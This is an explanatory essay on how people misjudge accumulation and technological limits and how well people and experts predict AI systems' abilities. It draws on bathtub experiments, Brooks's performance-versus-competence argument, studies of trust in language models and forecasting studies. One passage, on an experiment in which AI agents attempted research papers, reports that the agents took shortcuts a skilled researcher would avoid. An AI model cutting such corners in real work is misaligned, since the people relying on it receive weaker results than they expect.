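Booth Sweeney and Sterman (2000), in *Bathtub Dynamics*, showed business students at MIT a graph of the water flowing into and out of a bathtub and asked them to draw how the amount of water in the tub would change. In the easier version, the tub starts with 100 litres and drains at a steady 50 litres a second. The tap runs at 75 litres a second for four seconds, so the tub gains 25 litres a second and reaches 200 litres. Then the tap slows to 25 litres a second for four seconds, and the tub returns to 100 litres.

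In the harder version, the inflow starts at 50 litres a second above the outflow and falls steadily to 50 below it over four seconds. The water keeps rising for the first two seconds because the inflow, though falling, is still greater than the outflow. It peaks at 150 litres when the two flows are equal. Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman report in *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?* (2008) that fewer than half of the students answered correctly.

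Booth Sweeney and Sterman also tested students on delays, and the students made systematic mistakes there too. In the task, a factory's orders jump from 10,000 to 11,000 widgets a week, but the factory needs four weeks to change its output, so its warehouse stock falls by 4,000. Raising production to 11,000 would only stop the decline. To refill the warehouse, the factory has to make more than that for a while, such as 12,000 a week for four weeks.

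Cronin and colleagues then tried a problem with no delays and nothing to draw. They gave 173 graduate students, all of whom had taken calculus, a graph of how many people entered and left a department store each minute for 30 minutes. About 95% could say when the most people entered and when the most left, but only 44% could say when the store was fullest and 31% when it was emptiest.

A shorter version that the researchers used later shows what the students had to do:

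| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entered | 9 | 10 | 9 | 14 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 8 |
| Left | 8 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 13 | 11 | 15 | 12 |
| Change inside since the start | +1 | +6 | +7 | +9 | +10 | +11 | +11 | +9 | 0 | −4 | −9 | −13 |

The store is fullest after six or seven minutes, when people stop arriving faster than they leave, and emptiest at the end. Readers can see this without the bottom row by noticing which flow is larger and that the later losses outweigh the earlier gains. In the 30-minute version, 29% of the students said the store was fullest when arrivals exceeded departures by the most, which is when it was filling fastest. Another 17% said nobody could tell from the graph, so they underestimated what they could work out from it.

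Cronin and colleagues attribute such mistakes to a "correlation heuristic", the assumption that a stock will follow the same pattern as its flows. A government's debt, for example, falls only when the government runs a surplus. A smaller deficit just makes the debt grow more slowly, but people who reason this way will expect the debt to fall.

In *Understanding Public Complacency About Climate Change*, Sterman and Booth Sweeney (2007) gave MIT graduate students a similar problem. They explained that emissions add carbon dioxide to the air and that plants and oceans absorb some of it. They then showed the students a graph in which the amount in the air rises and then levels off, and asked them to sketch emissions and absorption that would produce this. The amount can level off only when emissions equal absorption. The students typically drew emissions that rose and levelled off but stayed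 above absorption, which would keep the amount rising.

At the time, emissions were roughly double the rate of removal. If 10 units go into the air each year and 5 come out, holding emissions at 10 adds 5 units every year, and cutting them to 8 still adds 3. The amount in the air stops rising only when emissions fall to 5. (Real absorption would change too, but the principle is the same.) The students were treating the atmosphere as if it could stay at the same level while more went in than came out, which no container can do.

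### Is the graph to blame?

Cronin and colleagues found evidence against critics' suspicion that graphs had confused the MIT graduate students who failed problems about bathtubs. Nearly all of the students in their study read the graph correctly when asked about arrivals and departures. The researchers concluded that the failure also persisted when they used fewer numbers, presented the problem in tables or text, chose familiar settings or offered rewards.

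Fischer and Degen, in *Stock-flow failure can be explained by the task format*, were not convinced by this. You can say when the most people entered a store just by finding the highest point on a line, so a correct answer doesn't show that you can read the graph well enough for the harder questions. The versions in words also still contained many numbers, so people may have started calculating without first thinking about how the problem worked.

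Fischer and Degen tested these suspicions on 277 people, either students at Heidelberg or members of the public. Among those who had to draw flows on a graph, as in the earlier experiments, only 16% were right. When they also stated how much was in the stock at the start and drew both flows as lines, 40% were right, although neither addition changed the problem. Stating the starting number also raised success on the department store text from 40% to 80%, but only 30 people were in that comparison.

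In another task, people answered the same question in words and then as a drawing. In words, 89% gave the right relation between the flows, but only 57% drew it correctly. When the two flows had to be equal, 22% drew two parallel lines, one above the other. They may well have meant that the flows should be "the same", so some of the people who failed at MIT could have known the right answer but drawn it wrongly.

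Finally, Fischer and Degen removed the graphs and nearly all of the numbers. They asked how to keep the water in a bath at its current level when the tap is running and the drain leaks, and 98% of participants correctly chose to close the tap a little. On a similar question about a piggy bank, 90% were right, and 70% correctly judged whether carbon dioxide in the air would keep rising after a given cut in emissions.

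These results show that most people understand the principle, but not that they can reliably apply it to unfamiliar systems. Someone can answer the bath question by remembering baths, without thinking about flows. The carbon dioxide question is a fairer test, and its error rate was 30%, compared with 2% for the bath question. Some of that difference may come from the format, because the carbon dioxide question also included percentages, and only about 36 people answered each question. But people outside a laboratory often meet these systems as graphs and percentages, in a company report or a news article about emissions. If they can apply a law only after someone has removed the numbers, they will often miss limits that they could have worked out.

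### From one performance to a whole competence

No simple law predicts what an AI system will get wrong, so people have to judge it mostly from what they have seen it do. We judge each other this way all the time, and it usually works. In his MIT Technology Review essay, Rodney Brooks gives the example of asking a stranger for directions. If she answers confidently and sensibly, we assume she can also tell us how to pay on the bus. Brooks calls her answer a performance, and the wider ability we infer from it a competence.

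He argues that the inference goes wrong when people apply it to machines. A person who says a photo shows people playing Frisbee in a park can also tell you roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether you can eat one. The image-labelling systems of 2017 could produce the same description but couldn't answer any question. Someone who saw only the description would have credited the systems with knowledge they lacked.

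This example is out of date, since AI systems can now answer such questions about a photo, but the mechanism doesn't depend on it. People tend to have certain abilities together because they learn them together or need one to learn another. A machine may acquire the same abilities separately or in a different order. If so, one performance is much weaker evidence of its other abilities than it would be for a person. Brooks turned this into a general law in *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, claiming that observers who see an AI system perform a task usually make a "wildly overinflated" estimate of its general competence.

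Brooks adds that people may be doing some of the work a system appears to do. He says remote workers were stepping in every couple of minutes to help driverless cars in San Francisco, and a shop without checkouts needed people to watch videos of its customers. An observer who doesn't know about these workers will credit the machine with what they did. Clever Hans's audience made the same mistake when they credited the horse with arithmetic his questioners had done.

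A driverless car's good performance can mislead even when no person is helping it. Brooks points out that many rare things happen on roads, such as tornadoes, tumbleweed and loose sheets of styrofoam, and that people handle them with abilities that have nothing to do with driving. A system without those abilities needs training for each such event. A passenger who watches the car handle an hour of ordinary traffic will see no sign of this difference, and may expect it to cope with a blizzard as a person would.

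In his essay for MIT Technology Review, he makes a similar point about the programs that beat the best chess and Go players. Human players can adapt to a small change in the rules, but those programs could not have. Anyone who inferred a general skill at games from the programs' victories would have been wrong.

Brooks also insists that language models, the AI systems that produce text, "cannot reason at all", and that calling what they do reasoning leads people to predict their performance badly. He may be right that the word misleads people, but "it doesn't reason" is no better as a guide, because people can't use it to predict which problems the system will get wrong. Someone who concluded from it that a language model could never solve a hard mathematics problem would be underestimating the system.

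### Measuring the inference

Brooks offered examples but no measurements. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 judgements to find out how people generalise from one of a language model's answers to the next. Each judgement had the same steps:

1. The participant reads a question and estimates how likely a language model is to answer it correctly.
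2. The participant sees how the model answered a different question.
3. The participant gives a new estimate for the first question.

The researchers took the questions from 79 tasks, which ranged from law and literature to logic puzzles. They didn't name the model, so participants had only its one answer to judge it by.

Most people didn't change their estimates when the pairs of questions were chosen randomly. This is often sensible, since a right answer about a television comedy is little evidence of skill at arithmetic. To learn more from each participant, the researchers trained a small language model called BERT to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and used more of those pairs.

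People's inferences were fairly predictable. BERT could distinguish a pair of questions that changed most people's minds from one that didn't 81% of the time. A method that used only whether the model's earlier answer was right did so 60% of the time. BERT also predicted that a wrong answer would change an estimate more often than a right one (46% against 32%). For example, people would hardly change their view of the model's chemistry if it got a simple question about color right, but they would doubt its chemistry if it got that question wrong, which is how one should reason about a human student.

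People can be badly wrong when they use a language model's answer to one question to predict how it will do on another. The researchers give examples from Llama-2, a model made by Meta. The model worked out how an economic quantity depends on income, but got a sum with single-digit numbers wrong. It kept track of players who swapped positions in a football match, but failed an almost identical problem. It correctly answered a question about the basis of morality according to Hume, but failed a question about whether a man who stabs someone or a father who takes away his son's games is doing something clearly wrong. In each case, people who saw the first answer became more confident that the model would get the second question right.

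### When a better model does worse

A model that can do more may serve its users less well. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that get all arithmetic right. One can do nothing else, and the other can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Students learn single-variable calculus first and need it for multivariable calculus, so nobody would expect a person to be able to do the second but not the first.

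Suppose a user has 100 questions of each type. They try the first model, see that it can only do arithmetic, and give it only the arithmetic questions. It gets all 100 right. They see the second model solve some multivariable problems, conclude that it is good at mathematics, and give it all 300 questions. It gets 200 right and 100 wrong, a success rate of 67%.

Whether the user is worse off depends on how much harm a mistake does. If a right answer gains one point and a wrong one loses c points, the first model scores 100 and the second scores 200 − 100c. The second is better only if a mistake loses less than a right answer gains. A student checking homework against the back of the book might prefer the second model, while an engineer designing a bridge should prefer the first. The engineer would do better still with the second model and a correct list of what it can do.

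Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in real models by comparing eight of them with the beliefs people would have had after seeing one answer. They scored the match from 0 to 1, where 1 means full confidence in every right answer and none in any wrong one. They also varied how heavily mistakes counted. If a mistake does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, a user should rely on a model only when at least 90% sure that it is right. If a mistake does 99 times as much harm, the user should be at least 99% sure.

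| Model | User needs to be 50% sure | 90% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, scored best when mistakes mattered little and worst when they mattered most. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, leading them to use the models where they shouldn't.

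The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. GPT-4 had the best score at the 90% level, and at the 99% level it trailed Alpaca, a much weaker model, by only 0.013. The scores come from 500 sampled pairs of questions, so some of that difference may be chance. They also depend on BERT's predictions of people's beliefs, because nobody had asked the participants about these particular models.

The scoring matters even more, because when mistakes are very harmful, the score depends almost entirely on how much people would doubt the model's wrong answers. The researchers adjusted it so that the number of wrong answers has little effect. The last column implies that people would have given a wrong answer from either GPT-4 or Alpaca a bit more than a 60% chance of being right. If GPT-4 got 20 questions in 100 wrong and Alpaca got 60 wrong (made-up numbers, but roughly fair to both), people would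 wrongly trust the equivalent of about 13 of GPT-4's answers and 37 of Alpaca's. So the experiment suggests that people are slightly worse at guessing where GPT-4 fails, but it doesn't show that they would suffer more mistakes by using it.

The finding that all the scores are poor is more convincing. People saw one answer and formed confident beliefs about others, but for every model tested, these beliefs only weakly separated right answers from wrong ones. These models are now old, and newer ones get most of these questions right. A user who carefully learned GPT-4's weak points may have to start again to learn where the newer models still fail.

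### Later experiments on AI

An earlier experiment suggested that people find it hard to learn an AI system's weak points from experience. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI system's abilities to be closely related to one another, and continue to expect this after seeing evidence against it. They also tended to overestimate the AI's performance relative to their own. This goes further than Vafa and colleagues' result, because these participants saw more than one answer.

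People also seem to expect AI to choose as humans do. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose in a series of decision problems, and the researchers compared these predictions with the choices that GPT-4o and people actually made. Their measure is 0 if the predictions match people's choices and 1 if they match the AI's. For example, if people give away $40 of $200 on average, the AI gives away $100, and participants predict $55, the measure is 0.25, because the prediction is $15 above the human average and the AI is $60 above it. On average, participants overestimated how similar the AI's choices were to people's. Even a user who knows exactly which questions the AI can answer could make this mistake, because it concerns what the AI will do when someone lets it decide.

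Errors about what AI can do also affect how much people expect to gain from it. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) used 24 tasks, half easy and half difficult. One easy task was to name an Olympic medallist, and the difficult version was to name five. The study found that people overestimate the benefits of AI on simple tasks. They may correctly believe that an AI system can name a medallist but wrongly expect asking it to save time, since typing the question may take longer than thinking of a name.

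### What the public and AI researchers believe

Comparing lay people with specialists can also reveal errors, if the specialists know the answer. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024 about whether AI systems can have experiences, such as seeing a color or feeling pain. The median estimate of the chance that some AI system already had experiences was 1% among researchers and 5% among the public. For 2100, the medians were 70% and 60%.

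The public also thought it more likely that AI would never have experiences, giving this a median probability of 25%, compared with the researchers' 10%. Overall, though, the two groups made similar forecasts, and they did not differ significantly on when they expected such systems to appear.

None of this shows that either group is accurate. Nobody has a test that could settle whether an AI system feels anything, and the researchers are experts on building AI rather than on subjective experience. Even if the public agreed with them perfectly, both groups might be wrong. Both were also unsure whether people would recognise an AI system that had experiences if one existed, giving this a median probability of 60%.

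The survey did find one disagreement that bears on judgements of ability. Most of the public thought that an AI system would need experiences to do the work of a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books as well as a person does, but at most half of the researchers thought so for any task on the list. If the public is wrong, this belief could lead people to underestimate machines, because anyone who is sure that machines feel nothing will conclude that they cannot do these jobs as well as a person. It could also lead people to overestimate a machine that does one of these jobs well, because they may conclude that it has feelings.

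### Too much credit or too little?

In several of these experiments, people overestimated the system. Students expected too much from the atmosphere, and other participants overestimated how well an AI did compared with themselves, or how much it would help with simple tasks. But whether researchers find overestimation or underestimation can depend on what they ask. A survey that only asks about things a phone can't do will reveal owners who overestimate the phone, but not those who underestimate it. An owner who answered "no" to every question would get a perfect score, even if they also thought the phone couldn't take pictures.

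To test fairly whether people overestimate or underestimate a machine, a survey needs about as many true claims as false ones. Suppose an owner reads five true and five false claims about what their phone can do, and accepts all the true ones and three of the false ones. They have made three overestimates and no underestimates. An owner who accepts two of the true claims and none of the false ones has made three underestimates. Both owners get seven out of ten, but on a survey with only the false claims, the first would score 40% and the second 100%.

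People probably both overestimate and underestimate AI. If BERT's predictions are right, people who see a model fail a simple question about color will often doubt its ability in chemistry too, and so will underestimate a model that is good at chemistry. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), which presents a mathematical model of people working with AI, describes cases of both errors but doesn't measure how common they are. People who overestimate the AI put in less effort and check its work less. Underestimates arise where AI is new and practitioners are sceptical, and the paper argues that they are often worst where working together would help most.

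The direction of people's errors may also depend on the time span. Brooks quotes Roy Amara, a cofounder of the Institute for the Future, as saying that people overestimate a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Brooks's example is GPS, a satellite system that the American military began to launch in 1978 for aiming weapons. Its funders nearly cancelled it several times in the 1980s, yet it now guides aircraft and helps to synchronise electrical grids. GPS is one well-chosen case, but the pattern has a plausible explanation. People who overestimate are often judging one design whose faults they haven't met yet, while people who underestimate are often judging a whole kind of technology by its present designs, as Comte did when he declared the chemistry of the stars unknowable.

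People judge best when the question is close to something they have dealt with before. Nearly everyone can keep a bath from overflowing, for example. Most people in Vafa and colleagues' pilot also kept their estimates the same when a model's answer was unrelated to the next question, so they don't treat every success as proof of general ability. They go wrong more often when two tasks look related but the relation holds only for people, not for the machine. In such cases, a user can't rely on a sense of what ought to be easy and is better off testing the machine on a few of the actual tasks, including ones that seem easy.

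## Does knowing the mechanism make someone a better judge of limits?

Testing a machine on a few real tasks helps a user who doesn't know how it works. Learning how it works ought to help more. Psychologists have checked this by teaching only some people a device's mechanism. Specialists provide another check because they know mechanisms best, and some of them have declared things impossible that other people later did.

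### A phaser and a sugar factory

In a well-known experiment of this kind, published in 1984, David Kieras and Susan Bovair taught participants to operate a control panel with a few switches, buttons and lights. One group learned the procedures by rote. The other group first learned that the panel supposedly controlled a weapon on the starship Enterprise, and that power flowed from the ship through a booster and then through either of two accumulators to the weapon. They then had the same training as the first group.

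The people who knew the mechanism learned the procedures in 28% less time. When a procedure contained unnecessary steps, they took the shortcut 40% of the time, compared with 8% for the rote group. In a further experiment, people had to work out the procedures themselves, and those who knew the mechanism found this much easier. Kieras and Bovair then varied what they taught. Learning which control affected which component helped, while the story and the general principles made little difference.

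Most of the procedures covered ordinary use, but some tested a limit by dealing with a panel that had a faulty part. Someone who knows that power can take either route can infer that the weapon will still fire if one accumulator fails, but not if the booster does. A rote learner has to remember each case separately. But the participants who were taught the mechanism had an advantage over most owners, because their model was complete and correct.

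People can also control a system quite well without a model they can put into words. In another experiment from 1984, Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent asked participants to run a simulated sugar factory. Each turn they chose the number of workers, and they aimed to keep output at 9,000 tons. The simulation used this rule:

new output = 2 × workers − previous output

Workers are in hundreds and output is in thousands of tons, and the computer added a random error of up to 1,000 tons either way. Under this rule, output can change sharply even when the workforce stays the same. If the factory is producing 6,000 tons and the manager hires 900 workers, output jumps to about 12,000, then falls back to about 6,000 if he keeps the same 900.

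Over sets of 30 turns, participants hit the target more often, but they got no better at answering questions about how the workforce affected output. By contrast, participants who received instructions on how to control the factory answered more questions correctly but ran it no better, unless they also had to justify their decisions aloud.

This experiment tested only ordinary use. Zoltan Dienes and Richard Fahey found in 1995 that people who had practised the task mostly knew what to do in situations they had already met. Someone who knew the rule could also work out which outputs were sustainable. When output is steady, it equals the previous output, so output in thousands of tons must equal workers in hundreds. The simulation allowed at most 1,200 workers, so nobody could have held output at 15,000 tons. A skilled manager who had only ever aimed for 9,000 tons could not have derived this.

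### A wheel that got faster

In 2019, Maxime Derex and colleagues tested whether a technology can improve while its makers' understanding stays the same. They used a four-spoked wheel that rolled down a sloping track one metre long, with a weight that could slide along each spoke. The positions of the weights affect the wheel's speed in two ways. Weights near the hub make it easier to set spinning, and an off-centre balance can give it a better start.

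Each participant had five attempts to make the wheel faster, and the next person in the chain saw the last two settings. Across 14 chains of five people, the average speed rose from 123.6 to 145.7 metres per hour, which cut the time to roll down the track from about 29 seconds to 25. Participants also looked at pairs of wheels and predicted which would be faster. The last people in the chains were hardly better at these predictions than the first, though their wheels were much better.

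In another 14 chains, participants also passed on a written theory of what made the wheel fast. Their wheels were no faster, and their understanding was no better overall. The theories usually covered only one of the two factors. People who inherited a theory about the weights' distance from the hub did better on questions about distance and worse on questions about balance, while those who inherited a theory about balance did the reverse. Having a partial model seems to have stopped people from looking for the other factor, much as Campbell's experts never thought about the speed of the air entering the engine.

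The experiment doesn't show that understanding is useless for building things. Four weights on a short track leave few things to try, and each try gives a result within half a minute. A rocket designer couldn't rely on trial and error in this way, because each test can destroy a rocket. The experiment also tested improvement more than judgement of limits, because nobody asked the participants how fast such a wheel could go. If a chain's wheels had stopped improving, its members couldn't have told whether they had reached the wheel's limit or run out of ideas.

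### Looking inside an AI system

People who rely on an AI system's advice need to know when it is wrong. Many researchers have hoped that a transparent system would make this easier. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested the idea in experiments with 3,800 people, published in 2021. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple statistical model, which multiplied each feature of an apartment, such as its floor area, by a fixed number and added up the results. The model used either two features or eight. Some participants saw the fixed numbers, while others saw only the features and the predicted price.

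People who could see how the two-feature model worked were the best at predicting its output. But they did not follow its predictions more closely when those were good, and seeing how it worked made people worse at catching its big mistakes. One test apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model gave bathrooms a large weight, so it priced the apartment far too high. Participants who could see how the model calculated the price corrected it less than those who could not.

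The researchers thought that the extra numbers had distracted people from the unusual apartment. In a later experiment, they told participants directly when an apartment had unusual features, and seeing inside the model was no longer a disadvantage. A simpler reason transparency might not help is that knowing how the model calculates tells you what price it will give, but you also need to know about apartments to judge whether that price is right. Transparency helped participants predict the model's next price, which tested ordinary use, but hurt their judgement of the unusual apartment, which tested the model's limits.

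Another approach is to tell people where a system tends to fail, without explaining how it works. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, asked 272 Americans to judge from a short profile whether each of 40 people earned more than $80,000 a year. Most of them had help from an AI system. The researchers chose the profiles so that the system was right on 32 of the 40, or 80%.

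To describe the AI's strengths and weaknesses, the researchers trained a second, simpler program to group people by whether the AI tended to judge them correctly. Participants in one condition then saw how accurate the AI was for people similar to the person they were considering.

| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| Its prediction, and a statement that it is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
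| Its prediction, and its confidence in that prediction | 82.5% |
| Its prediction, and its accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without an AI, getting about one or two more answers right out of 40. The researchers recruited the group without an AI separately, which slightly weakens the comparison.

The AI's eight mistakes are more informative than the scores. For four of them, the displayed confidence or accuracy was below the AI's usual 80%, which gave participants a fair warning. For the other four, it was misleadingly high. Compared with people who saw only the prediction, the last two groups were less likely to follow the AI when the display warned them and more likely to follow it when the display was falsely reassuring. So they relied on the display to judge the AI's limits, even when it was misleading. Behzad and colleagues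 suggest that showing accuracy for similar people helped slightly more than showing confidence, but the difference was not statistically significant.

These two studies suggest that knowing a system's weaknesses is separable from knowing its mechanism. Participants who saw the AI's accuracy for similar people rated their understanding of the AI no higher than other participants did, but they were better at knowing when to ignore it, at least where the list of weaknesses was right. The studies used different tasks, so they don't directly show that such a list is better than a view of the mechanism.

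### Three specialists who said no

Specialists have much better models than the people in these experiments. But Auguste Comte, Simon Newcomb and Ernest Rutherford each thought carefully about the subject and still claimed limits on science or technology that turned out to be wrong.

Comte, who taught a public course on astronomy, said in 1835 that nobody would learn what the stars are made of. He believed that looking at stars, which is all we can do, could reveal their positions, sizes and movements but not their chemistry. Chemists of his day needed a sample. Some of the evidence that would refute him already existed, because Joseph von Fraunhofer had mapped hundreds of dark lines in the spectrum of sunlight about twenty years earlier. In 1859, two years after Comte's death, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen showed that such lines reveal which elements are present.

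Newcomb, a leading American astronomer, argued in 1901 and again in October 1903 that a practical flying machine was beyond the materials and engines of the time. One of his reasons was that doubling every dimension of a machine multiplies its wing area by four but its weight by eight, so he expected a machine big enough to carry a man to be too heavy to fly.

His geometry was right, but lift also increases with the square of speed, so the doubled machine needs to fly only about 1.4 times as fast. Designers don't have to keep the same proportions either. The Wright brothers flew that December with wood, cloth, wire and a petrol engine, all of which Newcomb knew. According to Clarke, Newcomb then doubted that an aeroplane could ever carry a passenger as well as a pilot. The Wrights' machine did so in 1908.

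Rutherford knew more about atomic nuclei than almost anyone alive. In September 1933 he told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for a source of power was "talking moonshine". Physicists at his laboratory had recently split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each hit released about 17 million electronvolts, far more than it took to accelerate one proton, but nearly every proton missed. If accelerating each proton takes half a million electronvolts and, as an illustration, one in ten million hits, the experimenters use about 300,000 times as much energy as they get back.

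Rutherford was right about his apparatus, but the physicist Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of the speech and soon thought of a way around the problem. If a neutron could split a nucleus, and the nucleus released more neutrons, those could split other nuclei, and nobody would have to keep firing particles. A team in Chicago achieved such a chain reaction in 1942. Rutherford could use his model of the nucleus to see why one method would fail, but not to list all the other methods. Clarke's imaginary physicist was wrong about uranium for the same reason. The historian John Jenkin has argued that Rutherford was less certain in private and advised a senior British official to keep an eye on the subject.

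### Is Clarke's first law true?

Clarke drew a law from cases like these: when a distinguished but elderly scientist says that something is possible, he is almost certainly right, but "when he states that something is impossible, he is very probably wrong." Clarke attributed Newcomb's error to a failure of nerve, because Newcomb had all the facts he needed and did not follow them to their conclusion. He attributed Comte's and Rutherford's errors to a failure of imagination, because the decisive facts were still missing or nobody had understood them.

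The distinction is useful, but Clarke's examples can't support the law because he chose cases in which the doubters were wrong, as did the people who wrote the stories about visitors. Suppose scientists dismiss 1,000 proposals as impossible and 10 of them later work, so the scientists were wrong 1% of the time. A writer looking for good stories might collect all 10 of those cases but only three of the other 990, and would then conclude that such verdicts are wrong in 10 of 13 cases, or 77% of the time.

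A less selective example points the other way. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences, tired of reading hopeless submissions, decided to stop examining perpetual motion machines and claims to have squared the circle, doubled the cube or trisected any angle with only a ruler and compass. Nobody had yet proved any of these three constructions impossible. Mathematicians did so for the cube and the angle in 1837 and for the circle in 1882, and no perpetual motion machine has ever worked. All four verdicts by the academy's distinguished and often elderly scientists have held.

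The settled cases are also biased towards Clarke's law. One success can show that something is possible, but no number of failures can show that it's impossible. Apart from the few claims of impossibility that somebody proves, the only ones that get settled are those that turn out to be wrong, so the law would look true even if scientists had been right 999 times in 1,000.

In the 1970s, Isaac Asimov proposed a correction to Clarke's claim. He wrote that if the public rallies with great fervour around an idea that distinguished elderly scientists reject, the scientists are probably right. His claim is no better supported by data than Clarke's, but it covers cases that Clarke left out.

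In each of the three mistaken verdicts, the specialist took a sound limit on one method and extended it to every method. Rutherford would have been right if he had said only that firing protons at lithium would never run a power station. Kelvin made a similar mistake when he treated a limit for a solid Earth as one for the Earth. This pattern is more useful than the law, because a listener who knows it could reasonably ask a specialist which methods the verdict covers.

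### Brooks and the Frisbee players

Brooks's Frisbee example is a good test of this advice because enough time has passed to check it. In 2017, he wrote that systems that could label a photo of Frisbee players had "no chance" of answering simple questions about Frisbees.

He was right about the design. A typical system of the time took an image and produced a short caption. It had no way to receive a question, so an engineer who knew the mechanism could tell without testing that it couldn't answer one. Any surviving copy of such a system still has that limit.

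The same limit did not apply to AI systems in general. In 2015, two years before Brooks wrote, researchers published a large set of questions about photos, along with systems that took an image and a question and answered a good share of the questions correctly. By 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 could discuss a photo at length and answer all of Brooks's questions about Frisbees. A reader in 2017 who took his example as a limit on what computers could learn about pictures would have badly underestimated what they could do six years later.

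Brooks's description of what the systems lacked, such as any idea of what a person is, sounds like a claim about a whole technology, but the evidence concerned a few designs. He didn't say that no computer would ever answer such questions.

Something similar happened with his claim that champion chess and Go programs could not adapt to a small change in the rules. This is generally true of a program that has finished training, but not of the method used to train it. In 2020, a team that included the former chess champion Vladimir Kramnik retrained DeepMind's AlphaZero on nine altered versions of chess, and it learned to play them all.

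### Can AI researchers tell which ideas will work?

Stories about famous verdicts leave out too many cases to show how well specialists judge limits. Several recent studies avoid this problem by choosing the questions first and then counting the answers. But their questions differ, so their percentages can't be compared directly.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, asked 25 specialists in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, to say which of two research ideas had done better. Both ideas in a pair had the same goal, and a published paper had compared them on several tests. The specialists, five for each of five topics, judged 45 pairs and spent about nine minutes on each. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), about what guessing would achieve.

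With only 45 pairs, this result is compatible with a little skill. If the specialists' votes were right 60% of the time, they would still score 22 or fewer fairly often. The researchers also chose a subset they considered challenging. But the other figures show no clear sign of skill. Accuracy rose to 60.0% when Wen and colleagues counted only the best specialist on each topic, but they picked the best after seeing the results. If five people guessed on nine pairs by tossing coins, the luckiest would get about 69% right on average.

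OpenAI's GPT-4.1 got better at picking the winning idea after training on past results, but not after training on explanations of them. Before training, it was right on just over half of a larger set of pairs. After the researchers trained it on 6,000 earlier pairs labeled with the winners, it was right on 77%. When they instead trained it on its own written reasoning about why each winner had won, it was right on about 48%. That reasoning was probably poor, since it came from a model that was nearly guessing.

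The specialists had to judge which of two ideas worked better. This doesn't directly test their judgment of limits, because both ideas usually work to some extent. People can understand exactly why each idea might help and still find it difficult to say which effect is larger.

In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked whether a particular advance would happen by a particular date, which is closer to a question about limits. Human participants answered questions about 100 events in AI, using evidence from before each event. They were right on 73.0% of the yes/no questions, while GPT-4o, an older model, was right on 52.5% with the same evidence. Participants also chose the correct method behind an advance from four options 67.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

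The participants answered after the events had happened. Wu and colleagues told them to skip anything they recognised, but some may have half remembered a result without realising it, so the 73% is probably a little too high as a measure of foresight. It also isn't comparable with the specialists' 48.9%, because the participants had a file of evidence and answered a different question.

In the same study, the AI model GPT-5.4 was given no extra evidence. It picked the right method for an advance 79.2% of the time across eight sciences, but correctly predicted whether an advance would happen only 49.1% of the time. Always answering "no" would have scored 57%. Many of the false claims were slightly altered versions of true ones, which makes them hard to reject. Even so, being able to tell how an advance would work hardly helped the model predict whether it would happen.

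### What twelve people expected of research agents

Judgements about a system's limits are most useful before anyone knows the outcome. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) collected such judgements from twelve collaborators who work on AI research, evaluation or policy. The team was about to give AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, the central questions of two unpublished research papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the AI model and additional money for computing. The researchers who wrote the papers would grade the results as if reviewing for a leading conference. The collaborators knew how the agents would work but not which questions the agents would get.

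| What the collaborators expected | What happened |
|---|---|
| A 30% chance (median) that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance | The authors rejected both |
| A 60% chance (median) of smaller findings that would interest the authors | Both agents produced some |
| Shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid (10 of 12 expected this) | Both agents took them |
| Errors that the agent could not escape (9 of 11) | The agents fixed every technical problem except one |
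| Cherry-picked results (7 of 11) | The team found no evidence of this |
| Obvious formatting mistakes (7 of 11) | Both papers broke the page limit |

The collaborators predicted the agents' research judgement correctly but underestimated their engineering. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and repaired their own computing environments, but they gave up on promising ideas after small tests and didn't rethink their plans after bad reviews. A person this good at engineering would usually have better research judgement.

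Two papers are too few to measure anyone's calibration. The graders also knew an AI had written the papers, and they had answered the same questions in their own way. A second run with a different model on one of the questions failed similarly, so the result probably isn't a quirk of one design. But the result is weak evidence about the next generation of agents, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models.

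### Experts, superforecasters and a straight line

A 2022 forecasting tournament offers a larger comparison. Its 169 participants included experts on subjects such as AI and climate, as well as superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events but usually no special knowledge of the subject. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known.

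Experts answering questions in their own fields were about as accurate as the superforecasters, and both groups did far better than educated members of the public. So if knowing the mechanism helped the experts, it helped no more than general skill at forecasting did. Neither the typical expert nor the typical superforecaster beat the simple rules of assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. Many of the questions concerned rare events or slow changes, which suit such rules. Taking the median of everybody's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, unlike the majority vote on research ideas. Combining forecasts works best when people make different mistakes.

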